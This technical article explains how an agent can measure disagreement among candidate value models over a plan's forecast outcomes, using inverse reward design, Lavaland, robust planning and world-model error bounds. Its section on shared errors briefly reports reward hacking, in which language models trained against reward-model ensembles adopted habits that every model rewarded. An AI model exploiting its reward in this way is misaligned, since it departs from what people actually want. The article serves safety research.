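# Checking value-model disagreement over the forecast outcomes of a plan

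## What it means to check a plan instead of a state

Checking value-model disagreement over a plan is a way for an artificial agent to act carefully when it does not know exactly what people want. The agent keeps several value models, which are functions that score how good a state of the world is, and all of them fit its evidence about people's wishes. Before acting, it predicts where a plan would lead, scores the predicted outcomes with every value model, and treats a wide spread among the scores as a reason for caution. A simpler agent would compare the scores only for the current state. The two checks can give opposite results, because value models that agree about the current state may disagree sharply about the plan's predicted outcomes.

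The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. A designer can write down the reward function for a board game, but nobody knows how to write a complete one for driving a car or steering a robot arm around a kitchen. Researchers therefore have the agent learn a reward function from demonstrations, ratings or comparisons. A learned reward function is one kind of value model.

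### Why several value models fit the same evidence

Evidence about what people want covers only situations where people have acted or given a judgement. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, point out that infinitely many reward functions usually fit a given set of demonstrations. Many of these functions differ only in states the demonstrator never visited.

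Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, illustrate this with the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a train is running towards people and the driver can divert it onto another track. A consequentialist reward function counts the people harmed, so it favours the track with fewer people. A deontologist one gives a terrible score to steering the train into people who were safe, however many others that would save. If every training case has either an empty track or fewer people on the current track than on the other, both functions favour the empty track where there is one and otherwise favour staying. Every label a person gives in these cases fits both functions equally well, so more labels of the same sort would not separate them. The two functions favour different tracks only when there are people on both and more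 of them on the current one.

Something similar happens with reward models for language models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. The 25 performed nearly identically on familiar data. At the largest size, their accuracy in predicting which of two summaries people preferred averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 candidate outputs, they picked different ones more than half the time. Some of these disagreements may be minor, since two of the 16 can be about equally good. But models from other pretraining runs also gave the winning output a markedly lower score than the model that had picked it, which is stronger evidence of disagreement.

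### World models, forecasts and replanning

To look beyond the present state, the agent needs a world model, which predicts the next state from the present state and an action. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties that distinguish a world model from other predictors: its predictions depend on the action, it can run repeatedly on its own output, and a downstream decision uses the result. To produce a forecast, or rollout, the agent gives the model the present state and the plan's first action, gets a predicted state, feeds that back in with the second action, and so on. The number of steps is the horizon.

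A world model can leave out much of the world's detail. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* by Bista (2026) stresses that a model used for control needs to predict the quantities that the decision depends on, and describes systems whose models predict little beyond reward and future value. An agent with several value models needs a world model that predicts more than this, because the forecast must include every quantity that any of the value models scores. If one of them scores the level of the water table, it cannot score a forecast that includes only how much water reaches the taps.

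A common way to use forecasts is to plan several steps ahead, carry out only the first action, observe the result, and plan again. Engineers call this model-predictive control. In Bista's sample program, the planner draws 512 random sequences of 15 actions, forecasts and scores each one, keeps the best tenth, and draws new sequences similar to those. It does this for five rounds, which takes 2,560 forecasts to choose a single action. Adding value models does not increase the number of forecasts, since every model can score the same ones.

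Researchers often train an ensemble, meaning several models for the same task, and use the differences among their outputs to measure uncertainty. When several value models score one forecast, the spread of their scores is value disagreement. The spread of outcomes that several world models predict for one plan is forecast uncertainty, which carries no information about what people want. Most cautious planning deals with forecast uncertainty. According to *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), earlier work on robust reinforcement learning mainly took the reward function as known and treated only the environment's dynamics as uncertain. Bista's own uncertainty penalty also addresses forecast uncertainty, since it deducts for disagreement among world models about the next state.

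### The two checks

Write $V_1, \dots, V_K$ for the candidate value models and $s_0$ for the present state. The state check is the standard deviation of the $K$ scores that the present state receives:

$$D_{\text{state}} = \operatorname{sd}_k\, V_k(s_0)$$

For the plan check, the agent takes a plan $p$, forecasts the states $s_1, \dots, s_H$ up to the horizon $H$, and adds up each value model's scores along the way. The spread is then the standard deviation of the totals:

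$$G_k(p) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, V_k(s_t), \qquad D_{\text{plan}}(p) = \operatorname{sd}_k\, G_k(p)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later states count for less. If the world model is random, the agent should run several forecasts and average each value model's total over them before computing the spread. Otherwise, chance variation in the forecasts can be mistaken for disagreement about values.

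If a plan check measures the spread of the models' total scores, disagreements at different steps can cancel out. Suppose one value model scores two successive states 20 and 0, while another scores them 0 and 20. With no discounting, the totals are equal and the check returns zero, although the models disagree at both steps. This is arguably right for deciding whether to carry out the whole plan, because both models give it the same value. It is less suitable for an agent that replans after each action and may never reach the second state. Measuring the disagreement at each step and then averaging, as Reddy and colleagues do when they look for forecasts to show to a person, avoids the cancellation.

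The plan score turns the spread into a decision:

$$\text{score}(p) = \operatorname{mean}_k\, G_k(p) - \lambda\, D_{\text{plan}}(p)$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how many points a plan loses for each point of disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues used the same formula with $\lambda = 1$ to rate single outputs of a language model. The penalty did not help much. The plain mean usually ranked at or near the top, and the cautious versions were slightly ahead only with smaller reward models on one summarisation task. The experiment involved no forecasts, so it is more evidence about the formula than about the plan check.

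An agent that runs the state check at every step will notice the disagreement when it arrives. Sometimes that is good enough without a forecast, but for the train it is too late. An hour before the junction, on an empty line, the state check returns zero, and it keeps returning zero until there are people on both tracks. By then, the two reward functions disagree about every remaining option. A forecast that reaches as far as the junction shows the disagreement while the driver can still brake. Unlike the state check, though, the plan check depends on predictions, whose errors tend to grow with the horizon.

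### A worked example

A manager runs the pumps that supply a town with groundwater. Two value models fit all the past decisions. The supply model scores the water that reaches homes and farms. The aquifer model does the same but also subtracts points when the water table falls below a certain depth, which has not happened yet. The manager compares two plans over three years. The example leaves out discounting to keep the arithmetic simple, and all its numbers are invented.

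| Plan and value model | Today | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Forecast total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump more, supply model | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Pump more, aquifer model | 10 | 20 | 5 | −5 | 20 |
| Pump as now, supply model | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Pump as now, aquifer model | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

Today both value models give 10, so the state check returns zero. After a year of heavier pumping, both would give 20 and the check would still return zero. It would return a nonzero value only after the water table had dropped.

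The plan check works on the last column. For "pump more" the mean of 60 and 20 is 40, and each total lies 20 away from it, so the standard deviation is 20 and the score is $40 - 20\lambda$. For "pump as now" the mean is 30 and the spread is zero, so the score is 30 whatever the weight. The two are equal when $40 - 20\lambda = 30$, that is, at $\lambda = 0.5$. Below that the manager pumps more, and above it the manager leaves the pumps as they are. (This uses the standard deviation that divides by the number of models. The version that divides by one less gives 28.3 in place of 20 and moves the switch to about 0.35, so a value of $\lambda$ means little unless one knows which formula went with it.)

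The horizon and discounting matter as much as the weight. If the forecast stops after two years, the totals for "pump more" are 40 and 25, against 20 and 20 for "pump as now". Even the aquifer model then ranks heavier pumping higher, and preventing it takes a $\lambda$ above 1.67. If the forecast keeps all three years but discounts by half each year, the threshold is about 1.55. An agent can therefore run the plan check correctly and still give little weight to the years in which the models disagree. Lengthening the horizon has a drawback too, because long forecasts accumulate model error, while short ones rely on an estimate of everything after the cut-off. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) handles this trade-off by weighting different horizons according to ensemble disagreement.

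### What to do when disagreement is high

Subtracting a penalty is the mildest response, and a large enough expected gain can still outweigh any amount of disagreement. If the supply model had given "pump more" a total of 600, the plan would win at $\lambda = 0.5$ by 165 points to 30, even though the aquifer model rated it as low as before. An agent that rejects every plan whose spread exceeds a fixed limit avoids this problem, but it needs an acceptable plan to fall back on, and it rejects good plans along with bad ones. The agent can also ask a person, but the question has to be about the forecast. Asking the townspeople whether they would accept the third year of heavier pumping would help the manager choose between the two value models, while asking how they like things today would not, because both models predict the same answer.

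How large $\lambda$ should be depends on what is at stake. Brown and colleagues contrast a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road with a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should treat the object as a hazard, but a robot that treated every new pattern as one would clean very little. Evidence from planners that penalise forecast uncertainty suggests that more caution is not always better. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) reports that some penalty weights slightly improved performance on three simulated control tasks, while stronger penalties reduced it on two tasks, one of which was among those three.

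Another reason to keep $\lambda$ moderate is that the standard deviation penalizes a plan for an unusually high total as well as for an unusually low one. Suppose one plan gets totals of 100 and 30 from the two value models, and another gets 30 and 30. The first plan is at least as good under both models, but it scores $65 - 35\lambda$, which is below the second plan's score of 30 when $\lambda$ exceeds 1, so the agent would reject it.

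Brown and colleagues avoid this by penalising only the bad tail. Their method, BROIL, samples many reward functions that fit the evidence and computes a plan's expected discounted total reward under each. It then maximises a weighted sum of the average over all the reward functions and the average over the worst few per cent, known as the conditional value at risk. (Their $\lambda$ multiplies the plain average, so a larger $\lambda$ means less caution, the reverse of the convention here.) Planning for the single worst case is the extreme version of this, and they argue that it makes agents too cautious to be useful.

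One of their test problems closely resembles the water example. A factory's machines age through four stages, and at each stage the operator can replace parts or do nothing. The cost of doing nothing is uncertain. It is low on average but has a small chance of being very high, and that chance grows as the machine ages. The researchers drew 2,000 possible reward functions and treated the worst 1% (20 functions) as the tail. The policy that maximised the plain average never replaced anything. The policy that looked only at the tail always replaced parts at the last stage and sometimes did so at the two stages before it. Other policies fell between these two, giving up a little average return for a large improvement in the tail. This is about as close as published work comes to the plan check in its pure form, partly because the problem is so small. The researchers supplied the rules by which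 machines age, so the forecasts contained no error.

### Scores need a common scale

All this arithmetic assumes that 10 points from one value model mean the same as 10 points from another, which may not hold for learned models. Eisenstein and colleagues explain why for reward models trained on comparisons. The training data determine only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so all of a model's scores for that prompt can shift by any constant and still fit the data equally well. To prevent such shifts, they added a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

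In the water example, an arbitrary constant makes the check give the wrong result. Suppose the aquifer model's scores are all higher, so that each of its three-year totals rises by 40. It still ranks "pump as now" 10 points above "pump more". But the totals are now 60 and 60 for "pump more", and 30 and 70 for "pump as now". The check finds no disagreement about "pump more", which is the disputed plan, and a spread of 20 for "pump as now", which is undisputed, and "pump more" wins at every $\lambda$. The state check also fails, because it reports a disagreement about today that does not exist.

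One remedy is to rescale each model's scores. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) subtract a constant from each evaluator's scores and divide by a measure of their spread. They estimate both on held-out data and warn that the rescaling may not remove offsets specific to one prompt. Another remedy is to score every plan by its difference from a reference plan. Measured against "pump as now", heavier pumping gets +30 and −10 with or without the extra 40 points, and the preferred plan again changes at $\lambda = 0.5$. Taking differences removes only offsets, so the scores still need rescaling if one model's points are ten times the size of another's.

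The choice of reference can also change which plan is most cautious. Brown and colleagues built a small grid of white and red cells with an exit in one corner. A single demonstration stayed on white cells, which suggests that red is worse but not by how much. From the far side of the grid, the shortest way out crosses red. The most cautious policy avoided red completely when the researchers scored plans by their difference from the demonstration, but it took a shortcut through one red cell when they scored plans by total reward. This happened because some of the reward functions that fit the demonstration also penalized white cells, which made a long detour risky too.

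### Agreement does not show that the value models are right

If two value models on a common scale give a plan different totals, at least one of them is wrong about it, but agreement doesn't show whether their shared total is correct. Afrin and Shihab prove a general form of this point about agreement. Each evaluator's score can be written as the true quality of an answer plus an error. If the true quality were lower by any amount and every evaluator's error were higher by the same amount, the scores would be unchanged, so no calculation on the scores can tell the two situations apart. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as a person's judgement or a measurement, or an assumption about how the errors behave.

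Shared errors are common in practice. Eisenstein and colleagues found that language models trained against an ensemble of reward models drifted into habits that every member of the ensemble rewarded. On a dialogue task, about half of the answers became lists, compared with only about 8% in the human preference data. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured shared errors among language models that judge which of two answers is better. The errors of ten such judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so together the judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. More accurate judges were not more independent. Three frontier models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected by chance.

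Searching over many plans makes this worse, because the planner picks the highest-scoring plan, and a plan can score high because all the value models overrate it. Afrin and Shihab show that, under fairly standard assumptions about the errors, the expected overrating of the chosen plan, ignoring any constant offset, is at most $\sqrt{2\log N}$ times the typical size of the averaged error, where $N$ is the number of candidates. That factor rises from about 2.4 for 16 candidates to about 4.0 for the 2,560 forecasts in Bista's planner. Averaging more value models reduces the errors specific to each model but not the errors they share.

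Suppose the town in the example lies on the coast, where heavy pumping can draw seawater into the wells. If neither value model gives any weight to salt, and the aquifer model's limit on the water table is deep enough, both give "pump more" a total of 60. The spread is zero, and the plan passes at any $\lambda$.

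## Inverse reward design: one worst case for the whole path or one for each step

The plan check is easiest to study when the forecasts are correct, because any disagreement about a plan's outcome then comes from the value models alone. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies such a case, in which a robot crosses a small grid. The robot has a map and a correct model of where each move leads, so it can list the cells on any path without error. Its only uncertainty is about how good or bad its designer considers each kind of ground.

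### The designer's reward function as evidence

A designer writes a reward function for the situations she expects in training. If she expects her robot to meet only dirt and grass, she doesn't consider lava. A robot that follows her function literally will give lava whatever score the function happens to produce, and may drive into it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written function, which they call the proxy, as evidence about the true reward function. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy the more true reward a robot would earn by following it in the training environment. Under this assumption, the proxy is evidence about the true rewards for dirt and grass but not for lava.

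The rewards in their model are linear. A path $\xi$ has a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of dirt, grass and lava cells on it, and its reward is $w \cdot \phi(\xi)$, where the weights $w$ state how good each feature is. Each weight vector is therefore a value model. Write $\tilde w$ for the proxy's weights, $w^*$ for the true ones and $\tilde M$ for the training environment. The probability that the designer writes $\tilde w$ is

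$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\big)$$

where $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature list of the paths that a robot following $\tilde w$ would take in $\tilde M$. The number $\beta$ measures the designer's skill. At zero she is equally likely to write any proxy, and at high values she rarely writes one that leads to bad behaviour in training. Bayes' rule turns this around into a posterior, a probability for each candidate weight vector given the proxy:

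$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is the prior, and $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the numerator's exponential over all the proxies that the designer could have written.

The training map has no lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero whichever proxy the designer writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and $\tilde Z$, and if the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot remains as unsure about lava as it was at the start. Weight vectors sampled from the posterior have similar weights for grass and dirt, but their lava weights range from very negative to very positive. These samples are the candidate value models for the plan check.

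Computing $\tilde Z$ exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so the researchers tried two approximations. One estimates $\tilde Z$ from a limited number of sampled proxies. The other uses a formula from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, as if the designer had supplied $\beta$ demonstrations of the proxy's behaviour in training.

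### Lavaland

The test problem, Lavaland, has four kinds of cell: target, dirt, grass and lava. The robot should reach the target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

In two easy versions, the robot has features that identify the terrain. The first introduces lava at test time. The second gives the robot two sensors that always give the same readings in training. At test time, one sensor reads the new cells as grass and the other reads them as a target. Proxies that rely on different sensors produce the same behaviour in training, so the posterior gives them equal probability. The cautious robot heads for a target that both sensors detect.

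In the hard versions, the robot has no lava feature and instead gets 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer rates targets at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2. To turn these ratings into a proxy, she either fits a linear function to 1,000 sample readings or trains a classifier to recognise the three familiar terrains and attaches the ratings to its output.

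The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. The paper plots these rates as bars and gives no percentages in the text. In the easy versions, the cautious robot avoided lava and was fooled by the deceptive cells less often than a robot that took the proxy literally. Results were essentially the same in the hard version with the linear function. The classifier version was much harder for every method because the classifier labels each cell separately, so it is quite likely to mistake at least one lava cell on a map for a target. The cautious robot also did worse because its candidate rewards were linear in the raw readings and could only roughly reproduce behaviour based on the classifier's labels.

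### Two ways to take the worst case

The robot cannot simply maximise its average score over the samples. With linear rewards, averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring once with the average weights, so the uncertainty has no effect on the choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used worst-case planning, and their appendix sets out two versions. The whole-path rule finds each path's lowest total under any single sample and picks the path for which that total is highest:

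$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{k}\ \sum_{t} w_k \cdot \phi(s_t)$$

The per-step rule takes the lowest score at each step and adds those up:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \sum_{t}\ \min_{k}\ w_k \cdot \phi(s_t)$$

Both rules look along the entire forecast, so both are plan checks. They differ only in the order of the sum and the minimum, but that can reverse the choice, as an invented example with two value models shows:

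| Path and value model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A, first model | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Path A, second model | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Path A, lowest at each step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Path B, both models | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The whole-path rule picks path A, whose lower total under the two models is 3, compared with 1.5 for path B. The per-step rule picks B because it scores B at 1.5 and A at 0. If one of the two models is right, the per-step rule's choice is a mistake, since A is better than B under both. A's score of 0 combines the second model's scores for the first and third steps with the first model's score for the middle step, and neither model gives that combination of scores.

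The sum of the minimums is never greater than the minimum of the sums, so the per-step rule never scores a path higher than the whole-path rule does. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*. Taking the worst case separately at each state is equivalent to planning against a larger set of reward functions that includes every combination of the candidates' scores at different states. There are up to 8 combinations with two candidates and three states, and up to $10^{20}$ with ten candidates and 20 states.

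For two value models, the whole-path rule is the same as the plan score with $\lambda = 1$, because the mean minus one standard deviation is the lower total (for path A, 4.5 − 1.5 = 3). With more models, the match is no longer exact, and the number of samples has an effect similar to that of $\lambda$. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 10 samples is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 is about 2.5 below. Drawing more samples to estimate the posterior better therefore also makes the robot more cautious.

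### Why the per-step rule did better in Lavaland

Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared planning methods on the two easy versions. The choice between the two rules mattered more than anything else they varied, and the per-step rule was substantially more robust. They suggest this is because they had a limited number of samples. The per-step rule works if each kind of cell gets a low enough score from at least one sample, while the whole-path rule needs a single sample that gives every kind of cell a low enough score.

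Suppose a map contains five unfamiliar kinds of cell, and each sample has an independent 50% chance of rating each kind as bad. With ten samples, there is a 99.5% chance that every kind is bad under at least one sample, but only a 27% chance that all five are bad under the same sample. If no sample rates all five as bad, errors can cancel along a path. For example, if one sample gives lava −10 and ice +10, and another gives the reverse, a path over one cell of each totals zero under both. The whole-path rule therefore scores the path at 0, while the per-step rule scores it at −20.

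The researchers scored the main experiment by counting runs that touched lava. This measure also favors a cautious rule, because it doesn't penalize long detours.

Gadot and colleagues got the opposite result in a test that did not depend on samples. They assumed that the true reward function lay within a distance $\alpha$ of a known one, which let them write the worst case as a formula. With Euclidean distance and no discounting, a path through 100 different cells loses $10\alpha$ if one worst-case function applies to the whole path, but $100\alpha$ if each cell has its own worst case with the same radius. They trained a policy against each kind of set and tested both on 1,000 reward functions that varied in a correlated way around the known one. Across the worst 5% of outcomes, the policy trained against a single worst-case function did better, and it was less sensitive to a badly chosen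 $\alpha$. Together with the arithmetic above, this makes it likely that the per-step rule did better in Lavaland because it made up for having few samples. An agent that can compute the worst case exactly, or draw a great many samples, has less reason to use the per-step rule.

The per-step rule is easier to compute. It gives each state a fixed score, so any ordinary planner can use it. Under the whole-path rule, a state's contribution depends on which sample is worst for the rest of the path, and ordinary planners cannot handle that. The problem is still tractable, though. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets it out as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem for which fast solvers exist. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $r_1, \dots, r_K$ be the candidate reward functions.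 The solver then looks for the visit counts that the rules of movement allow and that give the highest guaranteed total $t$:

$$\max_{\mu,\, t}\ t \quad \text{subject to} \quad t \le \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r_k(s,a) \ \text{ for every } k$$

Brown and colleagues solved a similar program with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

The solution may involve tossing a coin. If one value model assigns 1 to turning left and 0 to turning right, and the other does the reverse, either fixed choice guarantees 0, while a coin toss guarantees an average of 0.5. Grand-Clément also shows that the best policy may depend on where the agent starts, which is awkward for an agent that replans after every action. Suppose the two steps of a plan are worth 3 and then 0 under one model, and 0 and then 3 under the other, and the agent can replace the second step with a safe action worth 1 under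 both. At the start, the full plan guarantees 3 and switching guarantees only 1. After the first step, if the agent considers only what remains, carrying on guarantees 0 and switching guarantees 1, so it switches and its guaranteed total falls from 3 to 1. Keeping a running total for each value model prevents this. Under the per-step rule, the agent plans the switch from the outset and never changes its plan, but its guaranteed total is also only 1.

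### Worst-case scores need a reference point

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed that both rules depend on where each feature's zero is set, which is usually arbitrary. Subtracting the same list of numbers from every option's features shifts all the scores within a sample by the same constant, but that constant differs between samples, like the 40 points in the water example. This doesn't change the choice of an agent that maximises the average score, but a worst-case planner may choose differently.

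Suppose two samples score "go" at 8 and 3, and "stay" at 2 and 4. The lowest score is 3 for "go" and 2 for "stay", so the robot goes. If the features are shifted so that "stay" has all zeros, "stay" scores 0 under both samples and "go" scores 6 and −1, so the robot stays. If "go" has the zeros instead, "stay" scores −6 and 1, and the robot goes. The robot chooses an option with all-zero features unless every sample scores the alternative higher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such shifts in the training features don't change the posterior, so the problem comes from the planning step.

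They tried three reference points. The first fixes the score of the initial state at zero under every sample, so a robot that is very unsure tends to stay where it is. The second gives a score of zero to the average features that the proxy would have produced in training, so an unsure robot tries to reproduce its training behaviour. The third compares a path with the alternatives available on the same map. It subtracts

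$$c_k = \log \int \exp\big(w_k \cdot \phi(\xi)\big)\, d\xi$$

from each path's score under sample $k$, where the integral runs over all possible paths. The result is the log-probability that a roughly rational agent with weights $w_k$ would take the path. A path then does well if it compares favourably with the other options under every sample, and a sample that gives high scores to everything gains no advantage.

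The training features worked best. The researchers attribute this to the test map resembling the training map apart from the lava, so the robot could usually find a path much like the ones it knew. They expect the right choice to vary. On a map with no familiar-looking route, staying put may be the better fallback. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, which measures performance against a demonstrator, notes that an agent with such a reference point is not limited to copying and can outperform the demonstrator in states that are clearly good or bad under its candidate reward functions.

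A recent method builds the reference point into the set of candidates. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a proxy and a reference policy. Their candidates are all the reward functions that have a correlation of $r$ with the proxy in the situations that the reference policy visits. They rescale every candidate so that its average under the reference policy is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, which removes arbitrary offsets and units alike. They then take one worst case for the entire policy, as in the whole-path rule, but with a formula in place of samples. Compared with the reference policy, a policy $\pi$ is guaranteed to gain at least

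$$r\, P(\pi) - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi) - P(\pi)^2}$$

where $P(\pi)$ is its average rescaled proxy reward and $\chi^2(\pi)$ measures how much its visits differ from those of the reference policy. At $r = 0.9$, the second square root costs about half as much per unit as the proxy reward earns. At $r = 0.4$ it costs more than twice as much.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in simulations of traffic control, pandemic response, glucose monitoring and tomato watering, and in training a language model. It had better worst-case scores than ORPO, an earlier method that also penalises departures from the reference policy, and its true reward was competitive. The new method maximises the worst-case score, so it was likely to do better on that measure. In a more informative test, the researchers drew 1,000 reward functions at each of several levels of correlation for the traffic and pandemic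 tasks. The method had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels. On the language-model task, an ensemble of reward models of the kind Eisenstein and colleagues studied improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy.

The formula gives no protection in situations the reference policy never visits, because a candidate can assign them arbitrarily low scores and still satisfy the correlation. The worst case there is unlimited, as it would be for lava under a prior with no lower bound. Liu and colleagues excluded runs that entered such situations from the worst-case scores and reported separately how common the situations were.

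### What the caution costs

A robot that has seen neither lava nor treasure cannot tell which one to avoid. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. Brown and colleagues' vacuuming robot has the same problem if it treats every new floor pattern as a hazard.

How much this matters depends on the route around the unknown cell. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) built a small grid in which the agent knows the reward of every cell but one. A single demonstration doesn't show whether the expert would have crossed that cell. An agent that maximises the average reward crosses it, because crossing is worth 8.0 and going round is worth 5.2. If the agent subtracts two standard deviations, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and the agent goes round.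 On these figures, the agent switches routes when it subtracts about 1.1 standard deviations.

The same researchers compared two agents on 100 random grids, each with known rules of movement and five short demonstrations. One agent maximised its average return over the posterior, and the other, more cautious agent maximised its average over the worst tenth of the reward functions. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best possible policy gets 100 under the true reward. With an accurate but slow method of sampling the posterior, the cautious agent scored 62.1 in the worst tenth, against 59.9 for the other, and the two were level under the true reward (75.8 and 75.4). With the researchers' faster approximation, the cautious agent scored 49.7 against 49.0 in the worst tenth, but 66.9 against 70.8 under the true reward. Only this last difference between the agents is larger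 than the statistical error. Switching from the fast to the accurate method raised the cautious agent's score in the worst tenth by about 12 points, so in these grids a more accurate posterior helped far more than caution did.

The policy that was best under the true reward scored −4.1 in the worst tenth because it did not avoid states that the demonstrations left uncertain, so a sufficiently cautious agent would have rejected it.

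All these methods also need at least one candidate close to the truth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that sees terrain as red, green and blue values. No linear function of these three values is likely to rank dirt, grass, targets and lava correctly, so the posterior would contain only wrong reward functions and its worst case would offer little protection. The guarantee of Liu and colleagues also holds only if the true reward function is in their set. Errors that all the value models share similarly weaken the protection. The model of the designer is another weak point because it treats her mistakes as random, while a real designer may repeat the same kind of mistake.

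### Adding a person's answers

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the best use of the posterior to be asking the designer further questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed this into a method in which a person repeatedly chooses among several proxy reward functions in one training environment. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extended the method to batches of environments and added a cautious planner for use until the agent has learned enough. For each environment in a batch, the person picks the reward function that produces the best behaviour there, and the agent updates its posterior after each answer.

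Using several environments made the answers more informative. With a single environment, the agent came close to the best performance after about 50 answers but never fully recovered the true reward function. With batches of five environments, it recovered the function after 30 answers. With batches of ten, it needed 10 answers, all to one question that the person answered separately in each environment.

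Liampas also compared four ways of being cautious. Two subtracted the variance of the sampled rewards from their average, with a coefficient of 1 or 100. The other two took the worst reward among 10 or 100 samples. Subtracting the variance with a coefficient of 1 gave the best combination of high reward and low uncertainty, and reached the best policy fastest. This coefficient is not the same as $\lambda = 1$, since variance is in squared units. A standard deviation of half a point lowers the reward by only a quarter of a point, while a standard deviation of 10 points lowers it by 100. All four methods work state by state, so the experiment does not test the per-step rule against the whole-path rule. It suggests that a mild penalty can work better than taking the worst case, even when both apply at each step.

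Early on, when the agent knew little, the cautious planner earned much less reward than one that maximised the average reward. Sometimes it stayed near its starting point and ignored the goal, which Liampas calls "blindness to success". The gap closed at about the time the ordinary planner became optimal, so caution reduced the reward only while the agent was still unsure. In another test, each new batch introduced features the agent had never met, like the lava in Lavaland. The cautious planner began with about half the variance of the ordinary one, and both reached the best performance after about 40 answers. The answers came from a program that knew the true reward function, and Liampas expects a person to find the questions considerably harder.

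## How forecast error grows and distorts measured disagreement

The Lavaland robot has a correct map, but an agent that has learned its world model from data may forecast the wrong outcome. Its value models then score an outcome that will not happen, and they may agree about it when they would disagree about the real one, or the reverse. How far ahead the plan check works therefore depends on how fast small prediction errors grow.

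### How small errors compound

Suppose the groundwater manager's world model predicts the depth of the water table month by month. Given the correct depth for one month, it predicts the next month's depth with an error of at most $\epsilon = 0.01$ metres. (The numbers in the groundwater examples are illustrative, and the arithmetic on them doesn't come from a published study.)

How the error grows depends on a second number, the Lipschitz constant $L$. If two starting depths differ by some amount, the model's predictions for the next month differ by at most $L$ times that amount. In an aquifer that refills towards a natural level, differences shrink and $L$ is below 1. If a low water table lets the ground compact, so that less rain soaks in, differences can widen and $L$ is above 1.

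Let $e_h$ be the error after $h$ months. The model then starts its next prediction from a depth that is already wrong by $e_h$. It turns this into an error of at most $L e_h$ and adds at most $\epsilon$ of its own:

$$e_{h+1} \le L\, e_h + \epsilon$$

The forecast begins at a measured depth, so $e_0 = 0$. That gives $e_1 \le \epsilon$, then $e_2 \le \epsilon(1 + L)$, then $e_3 \le \epsilon(1 + L + L^2)$, and in general

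$$e_h \le \epsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{h-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^h - 1}{L - 1}$$

When $L$ is exactly 1, the sum is $h$ and the bound is $h\epsilon$.

| Largest possible error (metres) | 10 months | 20 months | 50 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L = 0.9$ | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| $L = 1$ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| $L = 1.1$ | 0.16 | 0.57 | 11.6 |

At $L = 0.9$ the error never passes $\epsilon/(1 - L) = 0.1$ metres, however long the forecast. At $L = 1.1$ it can reach 11.6 metres after 50 months. To bring this back down to 0.16 metres, the manager would need a model with a one-step error about 73 times smaller.

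Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of the bound that also covers random worlds, measuring error as the distance between the predicted and true probability distributions. They also showed that $L$ can be the smaller of the world model's constant and the real world's, and that the bound is exact for some simple linear systems. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) derives the same bound and concludes that training a model for one-step accuracy controls its planning errors only indirectly.

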